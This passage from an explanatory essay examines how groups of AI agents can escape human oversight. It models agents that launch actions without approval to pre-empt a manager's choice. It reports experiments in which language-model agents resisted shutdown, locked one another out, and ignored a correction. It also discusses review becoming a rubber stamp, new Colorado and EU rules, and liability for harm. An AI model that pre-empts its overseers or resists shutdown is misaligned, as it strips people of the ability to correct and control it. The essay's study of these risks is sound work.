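Agrawal and colleagues then ask whether agents that would each wait for a human when acting alone would also wait when acting together. In their example, a firm puts one agent in charge of each of two possible advertising campaigns. Both agents report to the same marketing manager, who knows what each campaign is worth but makes mistakes at the rate β = 1. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share one budget and are worth 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ to the firm.

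Both agents want the firm to do well, but they disagree about the facts. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = 1. Alone, each would wait, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5. The table shows what they expect when both are present, with agent 1's figure first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
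| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching, which gives it 0.41 instead of 0.39. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both launching is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, meaning the only outcome where neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. Both agents expect less than if they had both waited, and neither has asked the manager.

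The agents launch to stop the manager from choosing an option they expect to go badly. If agent 1 waits, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. By launching, agent 1 rules that out and takes 40% of the budget away from campaign 2.

The agents in this example are close to ignoring the manager even when alone, but the result doesn't depend on this. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when one agent acts, the other should apply the waiting rule to the difference its own action would make (its marginal contribution). By that rule, launching together remains an equilibrium here whenever each agent values its own campaign at some amount above 0.3 and the other's at minus that amount.

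Whether the agents wait also depends on how reliable they think the manager is. If they believed that β was 0.4, so that the manager had a 92% chance of allowing a campaign worth 1, each would prefer to wait even if the other launched. If the manager never made mistakes, an agent would never lose anything by waiting.

Agents that wait alone also wait together, however many there are, if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the separate values. But suppose that acting together adds a bonus of 0.15. An agent that values its own action at 0.4 then counts its contribution as 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting when the other agent acts. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge", which is a little strong, since an agent that valued its action at 0.1 would keep waiting until the bonus exceeded 0.4. Still, the values of many consequential decisions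 don't simply add. For example, two loans to one household or two drugs for one patient can be safe separately but harmful together.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues uses a different example, in which two countries' agents respond to a cyber crisis. Each side gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria here, and an agent expects to do better by acting only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. A credible signal that the other agent is waiting could therefore prevent both from acting. Such a signal would not prevent the bad outcome in the advertising example, because agent 1 gains by launching even when it knows that agent 2 is waiting. Neither example allows the agents to communicate or to move one after the other.

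### Do language models behave like the players?

The players in these games calculate expected payoffs from fixed beliefs. Training may have made a language model likely to ask permission, or to press on, without any such calculation. The games can show that testing agents separately doesn't establish that a group will defer, but we can't use them to predict what a particular group will do.

There is little direct evidence on whether people can keep control of groups of agents. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on language models resisted shutdown in order to finish a task, in one case despite explicit instructions to allow it. These results cast doubt on the assumption that an agent acting alone would defer to people, but the experiments tested one agent at a time, so they don't show what happens in groups.

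In experiments on groups of language models, Anthropic's agents locked one another out of a shared program, which resembles the game, but Opus 5 agents never cancelled another user's job. A group might also stop deferring because its members follow one another's example, as in Check Point's experiment, even if no agent is trying to pre-empt another.

The move called "launch" overrides the manager's off switch. If software outside the agents blocks any launch the manager hasn't approved, the agents can't pre-empt anyone, whatever they believe. An organisation that owns all the agents can arrange this. When the agents have different owners, there may be no single switch, and an owner who stops one agent may leave the decision to the remaining agents. Stopping agents can also do harm, so a hospital that halts its scheduling agents needs staff who can take over.

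### When approval becomes a formality

Stopping a whole group of agents is excessive when only one decision is wrong. The usual way to catch a wrong decision is to require a person's approval before it takes effect. Kaptein and colleagues value this step because someone who sees everything an agent has done can exercise judgement that no rule could replicate. But they argue against relying on it alone. The harm may already have happened by the time the agent asks for approval. A fleet of agents can produce more requests than people can read. An attacker can also lead an agent through a series of harmless-looking steps to a request that the reviewer has no obvious reason to refuse.

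A reviewer's ability to catch mistakes depends heavily on what they see. In a chain such as the bank's loan process, the last agent's output contains the least evidence. A loan officer who sees only that an applicant passed every rule can't notice that the first agent misread a payslip. Showing the officer every message between the agents would include the evidence but might make it hard to find.

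The number of decisions limits how carefully people can review each one. Suppose a bank makes 2,000 loan decisions a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour days. With five reviewers, each decision would get 72 seconds. Under that pressure, approving is easiest, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that review can become "a rubber stamp". They base this on general reasoning and don't measure how often it happens.

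If 98% of decisions are right, even a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. A better test is to mix known errors in with the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30%, then on a day with 40 wrong decisions, 28 would still go through.

People who review fewer cases have more time for each. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that software decide when to ask a person, what to show them and what their approval permits. The time saved depends on the work. The rule Wang and colleagues tested sent people very few mathematics questions but nearly all the law questions, and consequential decisions are probably more like the law questions.

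A correction also has to change what the agents do. In AI Village, the agents kept searching for the contact list after being told it was invented. Changing the record they work from is likely to be more effective than sending them another message. Some errors show up only across many decisions. A reviewer looking at one refusal can't see that the group refuses women more often than men with the same finances, so someone has to examine the decisions together.

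### What the law requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027, defines human review in unusual detail. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law does not list criminal justice, although decisions about liberty are among the most serious that could be automated.

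A company must tell people that it uses such a system. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have the authority to change the decision and training in how to review it
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
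- know the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output
- not simply default to that output.

This definition addresses much of what turns approval into a formality. For instance, a loan officer would have to look at the payslip itself. But the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with thousands of refusals may argue that reviewing them all would be commercially unreasonable. The right to a review also helps only people who use it. If a bank wrongly refuses 50 people and a tenth of them ask for a review, even perfect reviewers can correct only five of the mistakes.

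The 2024 act would have required more work in advance. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the new law replaces duties of care and risk assessments with duties to inform people. This is a loss for the oversight of groups of agents, because testing many cases reveals bias and spreading errors more easily than waiting for complaints.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's office plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as suspended after xAI sued over the earlier act. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan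 still gave 1 January as the start date for the new obligations.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they exempt systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review, whereas Colorado has no such general exemption. California's exemption gives companies a reason to pay for real review, but also to describe a cursory review as meaningful.

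The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems used in eight listed areas, such as employment and access to essential services like credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override an output or stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations.

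These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. EU lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty of human oversight itself stays the same. Raposo (2026), who considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes mostly provided more time.

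### Do these laws reach joint decisions?

Colorado's law covers any technology that processes personal data and whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person, so it would apply to a loan decision that three agents reach together. It can also treat the maker of a component as a developer. The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, but the exemption probably would not cover an agent that passes its summary to another agent for scoring.

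The EU AI Act places its duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems. A bank that links several agents to assess applicants could hardly avoid these duties by describing the agents as separate systems, since together they do what the act regulates.

Both laws are harder to apply when the agents belong to different owners. Suppose an employer's agent gives the bank's agents the wrong salary. The bank can explain how its own agents used the figure but may not know why the employer's agent sent it. Colorado's law also doesn't require anyone to test how agents affect one another, so a company could meet every duty to inform people without knowing that its agents amplify each other's mistakes.

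### Can responsibility run out?

Holding someone answerable seems to require finding out who was responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that this can become impossible when people and highly autonomous agents act together. They set four conditions, which they call axioms, for dividing responsibility among everyone involved, including the agents:

1. Only those who helped cause the outcome bear any responsibility.
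2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome, given what they knew and did.
3. At least one member bears more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

One measure of an agent's autonomy multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the share of its actions that its human supervisor would not approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.9 on the second has an autonomy of 0.72.

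The theorem applies to loops in which people and agents influence each other. For example, an agent recommends a treatment, a doctor responds, and the agent takes the response into account in its next recommendation. Let Λ be the lowest combined autonomy of any agent in such a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee what the loop produces with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of every prediction depends on an agent whose beliefs and actions the others can't see. By the second condition, no member's share can exceed 1 − Λ either. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). This is less than 1 when

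Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

The right-hand side is the Accountability Horizon, which is about 0.67 for a loop of three members. In one of the paper's invented examples, a trading firm has Λ = 0.62, so the shares can add up to 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If Λ rises to 0.70, they can add up to only 0.90, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. A hospital example, with Λ = 0.175, is far below the limit. The theorem doesn't apply where agents never respond to people's reactions, as when officials read an AI system's drafts and then decide for themselves.

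### What is wrong with the axioms?

The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which doesn't match how people usually judge responsibility. If someone fires a gun into the air above a town, knowing there is a 1% chance of hitting a person, and hits one, the shooter alone caused the injury. Yet the condition limits the shooter's share of responsibility to 1% and leaves 99% unassigned, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Most people would hold the shooter fully responsible because the shooter should have recognised the risk, however unlikely the harm was. A company that deploys agents it knows it can't predict is in a similar position.

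The same example casts doubt on Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that an acceptable division always exists below the horizon. Their proof requires the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome to add up to at least 1, which an upper limit on each chance can't guarantee. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, but calculated the missing responsibility with the theorem's own formula. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real systems.

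The fourth condition offers less protection than it seems to, because software can hold some of the shares of responsibility. If the one doctor and two agents in the hospital's loop shared responsibility equally, two-thirds of it would fall to programs that can't pay compensation or lose a licence. A patient could have little recourse even though the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and transparency can't solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. But in their model, making an agent's beliefs easier to see lowers its autonomy by definition, so better records could bring a group back below the horizon. They also show how much the result depends on its conditions. If only 80% of responsibility had to be assigned, the limit for a loop of three would rise from 0.67 to 0.73. If it were enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility result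 would no longer hold.

The theorem is more useful as a warning about rules that divide liability according to individual fault. Colorado has such a rule for discrimination cases. 葉 (2026) reports in a Chinese-language news article, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, that developers and deployers share liability in proportion to their fault, and that developers are liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. Holland & Knight adds that the law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory acts. These rules work well if a court can separate the contributions, but doing so may require evidence that nobody kept when several agents have adjusted to one another and to a reviewer.

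### Paying for harm without dividing the blame

When courts can't divide a harm among the parties responsible, they can still compensate the injured person through joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga cite as a precedent. The injured person can claim the full amount from any one of those parties, which can then try to recover part of it from the others. The companies, rather than the person they harmed, have to work out each party's share.

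Strict liability would go further by making the deployer, the company that put the agents to work, pay for the harm they caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A refused applicant would not need to show which agent made the mistake or that anyone could have foreseen it. The deployer is a sensible party to hold liable because it decides whether to use a group of agents, which permissions to give them and how many reviewers to hire. It can also buy insurance and negotiate with its suppliers.

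The main drawback of strict liability is that a careful deployer pays as much per injury as a careless one, although it should cause fewer injuries. A small company might also have to pay for a defect in a model it couldn't inspect, which is a reason to let it recover the money from the developer. Strict liability also doesn't settle what counts as harm. If a bank refuses a loan that another bank would have granted, someone still has to decide whether the refusal was wrong. If the agents have several deployers, liability would need to be joint as well as strict, or each deployer could blame the others.

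In the interview *Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List suggests another way to fill the gap: consider treating some groups of AI agents as agents in their own right. To qualify, a group must represent its environment in some way, have goals and be able to act on the environment to pursue them. A well-organised company meets these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not. The law can hold a company liable even when no employee or director is individually to blame, and List sees this as a template for AI, though not one that would carry over in every respect.

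Whether a group of AI agents meets such conditions depends partly on its behaviour. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose treating a group as one agent if doing so predicts its behaviour well. They give the example of a learning system in which one part chooses actions that a second part rates highly, while the second part tries to make its ratings accurate. Neither part aims directly at the reward, but the whole system behaves as if it did. A test like this could help an investigator decide whether to examine a group as a unit, but it can't settle who should pay.

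The obvious objection to group liability is that it may let people escape responsibility. An owner could set up a group of agents with no money of its own, keep the profits and leave anyone the group harmed with a claim only against the software. List himself raises part of this problem when he asks how a court would punish such a group, since a court can seize a company's assets but an AI system may have none. The problem may soon become practical, since Argentina's government is considering legal status for companies run by AI, according to Franklin.

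Lawmakers could require owners to fund or insure the group and hold the owners liable for whatever it can't pay. The money would then still come from people and companies, as it should. Within a single bank, group liability would add almost nothing, because the bank is already a legal person that can pay. Group liability is more promising when agents with different owners cause harm together and nobody can tell whose agent was at fault. For example, a marketplace could require every owner to pay into a common fund that compensates the injured person first and recovers the money from the owners later.
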